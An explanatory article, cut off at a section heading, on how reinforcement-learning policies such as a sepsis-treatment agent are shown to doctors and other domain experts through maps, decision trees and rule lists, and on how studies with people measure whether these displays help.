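# Showing a Learned Policy to Domain Experts: Visualisations, Performance Measures and What Studies with Practitioners Found

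## What a learned policy is and what an expert can check

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer program has acquired from data or by trial and error. The program that follows the rule is called an agent, and it usually learns its policy through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the agent receives a number after it acts, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total of these numbers. Such agents can suggest drug doses, choose which wildfires to fight or help to direct air traffic.

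Domain experts (people skilled in the work the agent does, such as doctors, foresters and air traffic controllers) are best placed to judge such a policy. Few of them can read the code, and reading it would not help much, since training produces a table of numbers or a neural network. Researchers have therefore developed displays and performance measures that let these experts compare the policy with the goals, constraints and working methods of the job.

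### A policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Doctors give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, when fluid through a drip is not enough to keep the pressure up. They still disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described an agent that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. Its design illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

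A state is the description of a situation that the agent uses to choose an action. The AI Clinician uses 48 variables for each patient, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results, summarised over four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar summaries. Each group is one state, so the agent cannot distinguish between patients in the same group.

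An action is a choice the agent can make, here a pair of doses for the next four hours, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each dose has five levels (none, or one of four ranges taken from what doctors had prescribed), so there are 25 actions. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Here it is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. A trajectory is one patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards, which here covers at most 72 hours.

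The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so the reward for a survival fourteen steps away is worth about 87 points now. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

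To obtain these values, the researchers counted how often each action in each state had led to each possible next state, and converted the counts into probabilities. An algorithm then used these probabilities to improve the choice of action in each state until no change would raise the expected return. The finished policy picks the action with the highest action value in every state. Its 750 entries, each containing one of 25 dose pairs, would fit on a few printed pages. However, a doctor would learn almost nothing from reading them, because a label such as "state 412" refers to a cluster of measurements that does not match any kind of patient doctors have a name for.

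This agent did not treat any patients, so its designers estimated how well it would have done from records of doctors' decisions, a procedure known as off-policy evaluation. In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the agent and 56.9 for the doctors. The agent tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the agent's advice.

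### What a high return leaves open

A score of 84.5 means little to a doctor until it is converted into a death rate. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough conversion for rewards of this kind. If a share *m* of patients die and stays last *T* steps on average, the expected return is about γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m). In the AI Clinician's test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. With γ at 0.99 and stays of about fourteen steps, the average in the development data, the formula gives 58, close to the estimate for the doctors. The agent's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of between 1 and 2 per cent, a bold claim that an intensive-care doctor can judge.

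Even if the estimate were right, it would show only that the agent is good at earning its reward, which may leave out things the expert cares about. Here the reward depends only on survival, so the agent earns the same 100 points for a patient who goes home with severe kidney damage as for one who recovers fully.

It also leaves out blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional routine as setting a target for mean arterial pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stops helping, and only then starting vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues, early critics of the AI Clinician, objected that its reward ignored such targets. The designers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They wrote that trials had found no difference in mortality between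 different pressure targets, and that treatment that improves short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. Experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". So when a doctor notices that the agent ignores the usual target, this may be a defect or the kind of improvement on usual practice that the agent was meant to find, and the return does not help the doctor decide which.

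Safety constraints are an easier case, since experts can write some of them down. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, drew on clinical experts and the literature to define four hazardous decisions about sepsis. One was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Another was to give the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The AI Clinician's reward had no term for these hazards. Across 984,269 decision points, it recommended a hazardous action 20,079 times, slightly fewer than the doctors' 21,489. When Festor and colleagues retrained the agent with 30 points subtracted from the reward for each hazardous decision, the count fell to 18,929.

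The estimated return also fell, from 99.5 to 90, as expected, because the second agent's reward includes penalties that the first agent never faced. But someone who saw only the two scores would have picked the more dangerous policy.

*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) illustrates the main difficulty with the data using a simplified hospital with two kinds of patient, healthy and sick. Doctors treat the sick aggressively, but the sick still die more often than the healthy. If the state does not record who is sick, treatment appears to cause death, and "never treat" looks like a good policy.

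Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's designers, got a similar result when they trained agents on the same intensive-care database, with the same dose grid and four-hour steps. Their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors had almost never tried, above the aggressive treatments with known bad outcomes. In another run, the agent could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it did so far more often than doctors do. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but a breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

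Off-policy evaluation does not reliably expose such faults. The common method, importance sampling, weights each patient's record by how well the doctors' decisions match the agent's. If the agent always picks one action in a given state, a single mismatch removes the record. Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients still counted, and that their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating patients above all the others, because the only records that matched it came from patients well enough to need no treatment.

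How far this undermines the AI Clinician's own score is debatable. Its designers softened the policy for the evaluation, leaving a 1% chance for the doses it did not recommend, so that no record dropped out entirely. In their 2019 reply, they add that a bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have produced an agent that withholds drugs, whereas theirs prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. This seems a fair answer to the charge about untreated patients, but it does less to address how little data the score rests on, since a record full of disagreements still carries almost no weight. They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, patients had received the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, the agent recommends an action that doctors rarely took.

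The states can be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from different random starting points, with 100 groups of patients, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. No statistical test can establish that a state contains everything relevant to the decision. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether the state looks adequate, and consulting them on the reward too.

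### Three questions an expert can answer

A domain expert can contribute most by answering three separate questions, and each calls for different information.

To judge whether a policy's actions are sensible, a doctor needs to see the patient's state in recognisable terms, with the recommended dose beside it. The doctor would then notice at once if the policy recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a recommendation is wrong, however. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that an agent meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend what the team would not have done, and the team has to tell better recommendations from harmful ones. The expert's reason for objecting is therefore more informative than the objection itself.

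A few examples cannot show whether the agent respects a constraint, because it may violate the constraint in only a few states out of hundreds. The expert has to state the constraint, and somebody has to search the whole policy for breaches. Any breach then needs interpreting, because even a rule that seems obvious can have exceptions. In the data that Festor and colleagues used, doctors had left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of the cases where it occurred. Some of those patients may have been fairly well otherwise, and others were probably dying, with treatment deliberately withheld. The records did not identify these exceptions.

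Every action value depends on a prediction of what will happen next, and a doctor can often judge whether that prediction is believable without knowing anything about RL. To test their predictions, the AI Clinician's designers simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. The match is impressive, but because it concerns the treatments doctors chose, it gives much less assurance about those they seldom chose. The average can also be right even if individual courses make no medical sense. Clinicians who read simulated courses one at a time did find faults in a sepsis policy.

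### Domain experts and RL practitioners

Most tools for looking inside an agent are meant for RL practitioners, who build or train agents and may know nothing about sepsis, rather than for domain experts. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and identifies who needs an explanation in each phase. During development, it is the practitioner. Domain experts help to guide the learning, and during evaluation they help to decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training or has been given the wrong problem. After deployment, the people who use the agent from day to day need quicker and simpler explanations. A hospital doctor might help to train or evaluate an agent and later use it on the ward.

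During evaluation, practitioners check for glitches introduced during training, while domain experts judge whether the behaviour makes sense for the job. Retzlaff and colleagues expect that often only the domain expert will be able to tell whether a policy is consistent. This limits the choice of display, because a summary of the policy as blocks of program code may suit a computer scientist but is of little use to most foresters. Written rules are useful if they fit on one page, but not if they run to thirty.

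Little of the research has gone into visual tools. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts the work on explaining whole policies into four groups. The largest, with 88 works, makes the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree. Another 49 make the agent's surroundings or its reward readable, 29 summarise behaviour through selected examples, and ten use visual analysis. Five of those ten are interactive toolkits, and Saulières describes all of them except PolicyExplainer as designed for experts who are debugging, which here means RL practitioners.

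The count somewhat understates what a domain expert might be shown, because a decision tree is also visual and a summary may consist of video clips. It also excludes anything after 2024. Still, only one toolkit in five is for people who do not build agents, which is little to draw on.

### What a study can measure

Whether a display works depends on what one asks of it. Studies with people measure at least four different things:

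- What people say they like or trust. Participants rate the display, or their own understanding of the agent, usually on a five-point scale.
- Whether they can predict the agent. Shown a new patient, a doctor who has understood the policy should be able to name the dose it will recommend, or say which change in the patient would alter the recommendation.
- Whether they find its faults. Researchers can plant a defect and see who notices, or collect objections to a real policy and check them. False alarms matter too, because a doctor who objects to everything will catch every fault.
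- Whether their decisions change. Here the comparison is between what experts do with and without the display or the advice, and a careful study also asks if the new decisions are better. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, for example, scored the choices of 228 physicians against the ratings of a specialist panel.

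A display can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A doctor may like it but misread it, or understand the agent well and still prescribe as before.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field relies far too heavily on participants' own reports. Many papers on explaining agents involve no people at all. Those that do tend to ask participants how confident they feel or how well they understood, then declare the explanation a success without testing it on the task it was meant for. The answers also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers think explanations should instead be judged by their "actionability", the power to change what people do.

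They list several ways to measure how well people understand an agent. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is easy to score, but an agent may take hundreds of actions on the way to its goal, and a person can guess many of them correctly without understanding their purpose. Asking people to identify the goal avoids this problem, but it requires researchers to train several agents on different rewards and ask participants which one they are looking at. For sepsis, one agent might be trained for survival and another for steady blood pressure. Researchers can also ask about intermediate goals, though there is no agreed definition of the right answer, or ask what change in the situation would lead the agent to act differently. The time participants take is easy to record but very noisy. Where people and agents work together, researchers can measure how well the team completes its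 task and how often its members get in each other's way.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) later put the goal test into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward. One collected dots, for instance, and another tried to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred members of the public tried to identify the agents' goals with the help of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations, 34.9% with a forecast of its coming rewards, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% with a map of the parts of the screen that influenced it.

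Participants could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 with the video clips and 3.50 with the sentence, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the clips. With the sentence, only 21% of the answers they felt very confident about were right. The study used lay people and a video game, with four questions per explanation, and the two most successful methods came from Towers's own earlier work, so the ranking of the methods deserves some caution. Those limitations do less to explain the gap between how well participants thought they understood and how accurately they answered. The experiment could not test whether doctors looking at a sepsis policy would judge their own understanding any better.

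Gyevnar and Towers would keep the subjective questions, because how people feel about an explanation bears on whether they will adopt it. Confidence also becomes informative when researchers compare it with accuracy, since people who are confidently wrong may be worse off than people who saw no explanation. To check for this, they recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation.

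## Showing the whole policy as maps, trees and rules

A display of a whole policy has to describe each state in the expert's own terms and have few enough entries for a person to read if it is to be more useful to a doctor than the AI Clinician's table of 750 entries. Researchers have drawn the states as a map, grouped them into a few situations, or replaced the policy with a short tree or list of rules. Each method discards part of the policy, possibly a part the expert needed to see.

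### Maps of states coloured by action

In *Why? Why not? When?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) presented PolicyExplainer, an interactive display for people who do not build agents. One panel is a map that shows each state as a circle, coloured by the action the policy takes there. One of the agents they loaded into it chooses drugs for people with HIV. Each of its 568 states combines six measurements: healthy and infected counts for two kinds of immune cell, the amount of free virus, and the strength of the immune response. The agent can give either of two types of drug, both, or neither.

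The software compresses the six measurements into two coordinates so that they can be plotted on a page, keeping similar states close together as far as possible. A patch of one colour suggests that the policy treats similar patients alike, and a lone circle of another colour inside the patch is worth checking. One HIV researcher who saw the map picked out some clusters and an outlier, and took the clusters as a sign that the agent had learned to give the same drugs to similar patients.

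That is a fair check on consistency, though a policy can be consistently wrong. The compression also distorts some distances, so two points plotted close together may differ in an important measurement, and the axes have no units that would reveal the difference.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, drew a map on which position does have a meaning. Their method, INTERPOLE, learns a policy from doctors' recorded decisions, without any reward, and plots it against beliefs about the patient. Suppose a patient may be healthy, mildly impaired or demented. The three probabilities add up to 1, so any combination of them is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each test result moves the point. Each action *a*, such as ordering a scan, has an anchor point μₐ in the triangle, and the chance of the action depends on how far the current belief *b* lies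 from that anchor:

π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²)

At each point in the triangle, the most likely action is the one with the nearest anchor, so the triangle divides into regions with straight borders. η sets how abruptly behaviour changes at a border, and at η = 0 every action is equally likely. A doctor could use this map to see how likely mild impairment has to be before the policy orders a particular test.

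The drawing works for three conditions, but a fourth would require a three-dimensional figure. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, also objected that such a map hides how observations lead to actions. It shows what the policy does at 70% confidence in a diagnosis, but not which test results should produce that confidence. They drew policies as decision trees instead, partly because many clinical guidelines already take that form. Five practising UK clinicians rated how well they could follow each kind of model and preferred the trees. The survey was small and measured how well the clinicians felt they understood the models, but did not test whether they could find a fault.

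### Nineteen decision regions for low blood pressure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, simplified the policy before drawing it by letting the agent choose only in situations where doctors had chosen differently from one another. Their data covered 15,653 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure, with 123 variables recorded each hour for up to 72 hours. The agent could choose no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors, and the doctor decided the dose.

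To find the contested situations, the researchers first measured how similar patients were, using the 20 variables that best predicted what doctors did and others that clinicians considered important. They trained a program to weight these variables. For each hour in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, they then looked at the most similar cases. The hour counted as a decision point if doctors had chosen at least two different treatments in those cases, each for 20 or more patients.

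Finally, they grouped the decision points into regions. They split any group in which patients who received one treatment differed markedly from those who received another, because the agent might otherwise compare a treatment given to the sick with one given to the fairly well. They also split groups that patients kept leaving and re-entering, because an agent could treat such a loop as a way to put off death indefinitely.

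This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 decision regions. Outside them, the policy follows doctors' usual practice. One chart shows, for every region, how often doctors chose each of the four treatments and what three agents would do. A second chart lists the regions in order of blood pressure and gives the average measurements in each, so that a clinician can recognise the kind of patient. Other charts show how patients tended to fare after each treatment.

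The three agents differ only in their reward. One receives a point if the patient is alive after 30 days. Another receives a penalty at each step equal to the death rate among patients who received that treatment in that region. The third receives a larger reward when the patient moves to a region with higher blood pressure. Their recommendations are largely similar, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the advice does not depend much on how the goal is defined.

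The exceptions are more informative. In region 2, blood pressure is only slightly low and the other readings look unworrying. Doctors tended to give vasopressors here, as does the agent rewarded for blood pressure, but the two agents rewarded for survival or lower mortality recommend no treatment. A clinician can see that the agents disagree because they were given different goals. Jeter and colleagues had the same dispute with the designers of the AI Clinician, but here it is confined to one recognisable group of patients.

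In regions 6 and 7, the agents tend to recommend fluids and vasopressors together. Patients in region 6 have already had a lot of both and need a high concentration of oxygen, so doctors may hold back fluids to keep them from entering the lungs. Patients in region 7 have already had high doses of vasopressor. The agents seem to give these earlier doses less weight than doctors do, a specific objection that someone could investigate.

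Two of the agents would leave the patients with the lowest blood pressure, in regions 17 and 18, untreated, although doctors were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these patients could not have been saved, so the algorithm found little benefit in any treatment. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their sepsis policies, where it came from a lack of data on untreated patients. In this chart the pattern takes up two of 19 regions, and a doctor would almost certainly notice it. The agreement between the two agents is only weak evidence that they are right, because both learned from the same records.

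The restriction also helps with off-policy evaluation. The effective sample size, which measures how much of the data the estimate uses, was between 705 and 785 for the three agents, against 1,000 for current practice. Gottesman and colleagues had been left with only a handful of patients. The sample is larger here because these agents choose only among treatments that doctors commonly gave. However, this means they can never discover a treatment that doctors rarely try. The chart also omits every situation in which doctors agree, even when they agree on a mistake.

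During development, clinicians' comments led Zhang and colleagues to add variables and to concentrate on patients with pressure below 65. Over these revisions, the estimated advantage of the survival-based policy over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37, on a scale where current practice scored −0.67. The team did not run a controlled test of whether doctors find more faults with the chart than without it. They read the notes on 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the recommendation. The notes gave plans, such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons, so the team could not tell whether the doctors or the recommendations had been right.

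### A tree that answers questions

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Saulières distinguishes between policies that are trees from the start and surrogate models, which researchers fit afterwards to approximate a policy that people can't read. The distinction matters because a surrogate's actions can differ from those of the policy it imitates.

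PolicyExplainer relies on a surrogate. Its software takes the list of all states, each with the action the policy chooses there, and fits a tree to it. At each branching point, the tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold and goes left if the value is lower and right if it is not. Every state follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf holds an action. The user can then ask three kinds of question:

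- "Why this action?" The software follows the state's path and collects the conditions along it, merging any that concern the same feature. If one branch requires a virus count above 10 and a later one a count below 50, the answer shows a range of 10 to 50. The result is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action".
- "Why not that action?" The software searches for the most similar state in which the policy does take the other action. It then displays the rules for both states, so that the user can see where they part.
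- "When does the agent take this action?" The software finds all the leaves that hold the action, counts the states that end in each, and shows the rules for the three most populated ones.

Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with StackBot, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid that has to bring two boxes to a goal. It can hold both boxes at once, but they trained it to carry only one at a time, and the user does not know this. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for picking up a box, 350 for delivering one and 500 for finishing the job. The policy covers 10,368 states, each described by the robot's row and column, the positions of the two boxes, and the remaining capacity.

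A fictional user replays one trajectory and sees the robot reach the square with the second box, with room to carry it, then continue to the goal without picking it up. He looks at the action values in that state, but the value of picking up the box is only slightly lower than that of moving east, which doesn't explain the choice. He then asks why the robot does not pick up the box. The rule for moving east includes a remaining capacity of one, meaning that the robot already holds a box, while the rule for picking up a box requires a remaining capacity of two. To check whether this holds generally, he asks when the robot picks up boxes and finds that it does so only when it is carrying none.

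This habit would have been hard to notice from the return. The rewards for a completed job add up to 1,240 points before step penalties, and on so small a grid a separate trip for the second box adds at most 12 steps, which lowers the return by about 1%. Two questions to the tree were enough to reveal the habit, but the answers did not explain why the robot had learned it. The answer to "Why?" is a condition under which the action occurs, and the user has to judge whether that condition makes sense.

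The other two answers also have weaknesses. The search for a similar state uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between features. This works well on a grid. In medicine, a cell count in the hundreds of thousands would outweigh a score between 0 and 1 unless somebody rescaled them first, and the "most similar" patient might then resemble the first only in cell count. The answer to "When?" leaves out every leaf below the top three. A small pie chart shows what share of states each rule covers, but a doctor who asks when the agent withholds drugs may care most about a rare case in one of the omitted leaves.

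### How closely the tree matches the policy

All of these answers describe the tree, and they hold for the agent only where the two agree. Fidelity measures that agreement:

fidelity = states in which tree and policy choose the same action ÷ states compared

A tree that matches the policy in 950 of 1,000 states has a fidelity of 95%. Suppose that 60 of those states are dangerous for the patient and that all 50 misses fall among them. The tree then matches the policy in only 10 of the 60 dangerous states, or 17%. A second tree that missed 80 states, all of them harmless, would have a lower fidelity, 92%, but would be a far better guide to the policy in dangerous states because it would match the policy in all of them. An expert therefore needs the fidelity for each kind of situation and a list of the misses.

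A high score can also be easy to get. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, doctors gave no treatment in 83% of the hours. If a policy treated as rarely as the doctors did, a tree with no branches that always predicted "no treatment" would match it 83% of the time. Small errors also add up. If a tree matches the policy 95% of the time and its errors fall at random, the two have about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of agreeing at all fourteen steps of an average sepsis record.

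The choice of states on which to compare a surrogate with the agent also matters. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran their agents for 1,000 episodes in each of several simple games and fitted surrogates to the states the agents visited. Decision trees generally did better than weighted formulas (linear and logistic regression). A surrogate fitted this way is most accurate in the states the agent visits most, so it is likely to be less accurate in emergencies, which are rare. In one of the Ms. Pacman runs, the trained agent always took the same action, so a one-line surrogate would have matched it perfectly.

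Qian and colleagues also compare the returns of surrogate and policy to test whether the surrogate could do the job itself. This doesn't test whether it would do the job in the same way. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), the tree scored higher at Ms. Pacman than the policy it was imitating. Unless this was luck, the tree must have acted differently somewhere, and an expert reading it would have been studying a better player than the real agent. Thirty people with training in RL then tried to work out actions from this tree, and the researchers marked their answers against the tree's choices. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a participant could read the tree, not that they could predict the agent.

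PolicyExplainer's trees reached a fidelity of at least 99% on all three of its example problems. This is unsurprising, because Mishra and colleagues had a complete list of the states and the policy's action in each, and they let the tree grow until it reproduced the list. They describe the tree as overfitted. Overfitting is normally a fault because a model that memorises its examples tends to fail on new ones, but here the examples already included every state.

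The method fails when the states cannot all be listed. Even if each of the AI Clinician's 48 variables could take only three values (low, normal or high), there would be 3⁴⁸ combinations, roughly 8 followed by 22 zeros. Researchers then have to fit the tree to a sample of states and test it on others, where a tree that overfits the sample could do badly. For continuous states, PolicyExplainer selects the ones it rates most important, and a fidelity of 99% on that selection would leave the rest unchecked. Mishra and colleagues name self-driving cars and robot hands as problems that are still too difficult.

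A tree with near-perfect fidelity may be too large to read. PolicyExplainer avoids this problem by showing only the paths that answer a question. Showing the whole policy on one page requires pruning. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports cutting a tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. Further pruning did not reduce reward up to a point, after which reward fell. The paper used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and left tests with readers to later studies.

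Using leaf counts to judge readability also assumes that the reader understands the test at each branch. *ReShap*'s trees for video games branch on 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. These numbers have no names, and the researchers used a language model to describe the trees in words. *POETREE* uses familiar clinical measurements, but each branching point in its working model weighs all of them together. To draw a readable tree, Pace and colleagues keep only the measurement with the largest weight at each point. The tree the clinician sees is therefore simpler than the one that makes the predictions, so fidelity is a concern even though the policy is already a tree.

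### What PolicyExplainer's two studies measured

In the first study, ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of RL used both PolicyExplainer and a text-only alternative. The text came from an established method for describing a robot's policy in sentences. For each kind of question, the students read three explanations of a simple taxi-driving agent in each format and told the experimenter when they believed they had understood.

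| Question | Mean time with PolicyExplainer | Mean time with text (completed trials only) |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The average times for text exclude trials that students abandoned because they found the sentences too long and confusing. If those were the hardest trials, the averages make text look faster than it was, and the apparent tie on "When?" is probably not real. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many trials in each format ended in success, which would have been more useful.

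The students rated PolicyExplainer much higher for understanding, trust and mental effort. In the trials they finished, they described the explanations correctly in both formats, so accuracy did not differ between the two. They were describing explanations they had just read, and did not have to predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

The two methods also differed in how much information they showed, not just in format. The text method lists every condition that applies, while PolicyExplainer shows a single path, or at most three. Part of PolicyExplainer's advantage may come from showing less, and a shorter text might have done as well.

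The students then explored PolicyExplainer freely for ten minutes, in the role of a supervisor who has to report unexpected behaviour. All of them looked at StackBot and found it the most interesting example. This was close to a test of finding faults, since the one-box habit was a planted oddity. But the researchers did not report how many students worked it out, and they had no comparison group without the explanations.

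The second study involved three researchers in HIV and vaccines, each with at least four years' experience and none with technical knowledge of RL. Over several weeks they corresponded with the team and joined sessions in which they decided what to look at while a visualisation specialist operated the display. They found the display clear and interpreted its explanations correctly. Two said the questions helped them think through other possibilities, and one singled out "Why not?". One wanted confidence values in place of action values, and one wanted more annotation for people who do not know computer science.

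These comments are useful for designing a display, but they do not show whether the researchers could have used it without the specialist, who supplied the technical skill. Nobody measured whether the researchers could predict the agent's prescriptions, caught any bad ones, or would have treated a patient differently afterwards.

### The same policy as a tree, a text and a program

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, ran a cleaner comparison by presenting the same information about one policy in four ways. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It was itself a decision tree, three levels deep, so the explanations did not have to approximate it. Each of 231 people recruited online saw one version: the tree as a diagram, a text generated from a template, a text reworded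 and indented for easier reading, or a program made of if-else statements.

Participants first watched four eight-second clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with the explanation. Finally, they rated the explanation for usefulness, ease of use and trust. The study thus measured separately whether people could use an explanation and whether they liked it.

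People made the best predictions with the diagram. After adjusting for how well people had done beforehand, those who saw the diagram got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those who saw the reworded text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the plain text. On a score that also rewarded well-placed confidence, people did better with either the diagram or the program than with the reworded text. But they rated the reworded text as more useful than the diagram or the program. They found the program harder to use than all the other versions, and one participant called it "functionally useless". The study detected no difference in trust between the formats.

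Towers and colleagues found the same gap between how informed people felt and how informed they were with Ms. Pacman. This gap makes PolicyExplainer's ratings weaker evidence on their own. It is less of a reason to doubt trees, since people in this study underrated the tree.

Only 46 of the participants reported any experience with computer science. For people with less experience, the comparison shifted in favour of the reworded text, in both their predictions and their ratings. Doctors and foresters may be closer to this group than to programmers, though clinicians are used to guidelines in the form of trees. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that explanations should suit the person. A hospital could reasonably offer both a diagram and a text, if someone tests which one its doctors can use.

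The study had limits. It used a driving task, and almost everyone has some idea of how a car should behave. The tree had three levels, so it had at most eight leaves, and the participants had nothing at stake. They had to predict what the policy would do, but did not have to judge whether it was any good. Some had first seen a video in which the car crashed, which lowered their opinion of the agent but did not affect how well they used the explanation.

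### Rules extracted from an agent's behaviour

A list of rules can describe the same policy as a tree, and an expert can accept or challenge each rule separately. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted such lists from recordings of trained agents. Their method, inductive logic programming, searches for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples.

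A person first has to choose the vocabulary for the rules. In one test case, two robots fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse, and the vocabulary covers what a robot is carrying and where it can see a requested shelf, the delivery point or the other robot. The software translates every recorded state into these terms, notes which action the robot took and which it did not, and then searches for rules that fit. Because a person supplies the terms, the rules don't contain unnamed features like those in *ReShap*'s trees, but they also can't include anything that person left out.

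Some of the resulting rules are easy to approve, such as the one that makes a robot carrying a requested shelf turn right if the delivery point lies to the east. Others are puzzling, such as the one that makes a robot carrying a shelf nobody has requested move forward if it can see the other robot anywhere to the west. A warehouse manager would want to know whether the robot generally behaves this way or only happened to do so in the recordings.

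Veronese and colleagues propose several measures for such lists. The activation rate of an action is the share of the occasions on which the agent took it that the rules account for:

activation rate = times the agent took the action and the rules called for it ÷ times the agent took the action

If a robot loads a shelf 100 times and the rules prescribe loading on 80 of those occasions, the rate is 80%. This measures fidelity separately for each action, which the 950-in-1,000 example showed to be necessary. However, a rule to load a shelf at every opportunity would score 100%, because the formula leaves out the times when the rules prescribed loading and the robot did something else. The search discourages such broad rules because it also uses information about which actions the robot did not take. A reader who sees only the rate would still need to know how often the robot took an action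 when the rules prescribed it.

For the warehouse robots, the rate for the whole list rose during training from about 8% to almost 30%. Even at the end, the rules accounted for less than a third of what the robots did, though many read like sound warehouse practice. The rate was much higher for loading than for moving. Loading has one purpose, but a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns, so its movements follow no simple rule. When the researchers applied the same rules to larger warehouses, the rate for loading stayed high and the others fell. An expert could therefore give some weight to the loading rules and much less to the rest.

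Another measure, feature coverage, is the share of conditions in the rules that mention a given feature. In the warehouse, coverage was high for the requested shelves and the delivery point, and lower for the position of the other robot. The researchers checked this by scrambling one feature at a time in the rules. The activation rate dropped most for what the robot was carrying and where the requested shelves were. An expert who saw low coverage for something the job depends on, such as the position of a colleague, would have reason to ask why.

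The remaining measures compare two rule lists, for example before and after retraining. Syntactic distance counts how many rules the lists share. Semantic distance counts how often they call for the same actions in the same situations:

distance = 1 − (actions both lists call for ÷ actions either list calls for)

If one list calls for "left" or "load" and the other only for "load", the distance in that situation is 0.5. Two lists can share few rules and still produce similar behaviour. In the experiments, the distances kept changing after the return had levelled off, so the agents' behaviour was still changing. Someone who had approved an earlier version could not conclude from an unchanged score that the approval still held.

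Veronese and colleagues chose measures that need no human participants because they think the results of user studies vary too much between groups. They present the measures as a complement to user studies and leave tests with domain experts to future work. The measures can show how much of an agent's behaviour a rule list captures, but it is still unknown whether a warehouse manager would read the list correctly or object to a faulty rule.

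## Choosing which situations to show

An expert can also judge an agent by watching it work, but seldom has time to watch much. A doctor who spent two minutes on each admission in the AI Clinician's test data would need more than 2,600 hours. The expert can therefore see only a few situations, and their opinion of the agent will depend on which ones are selected.

### Moments when the action matters

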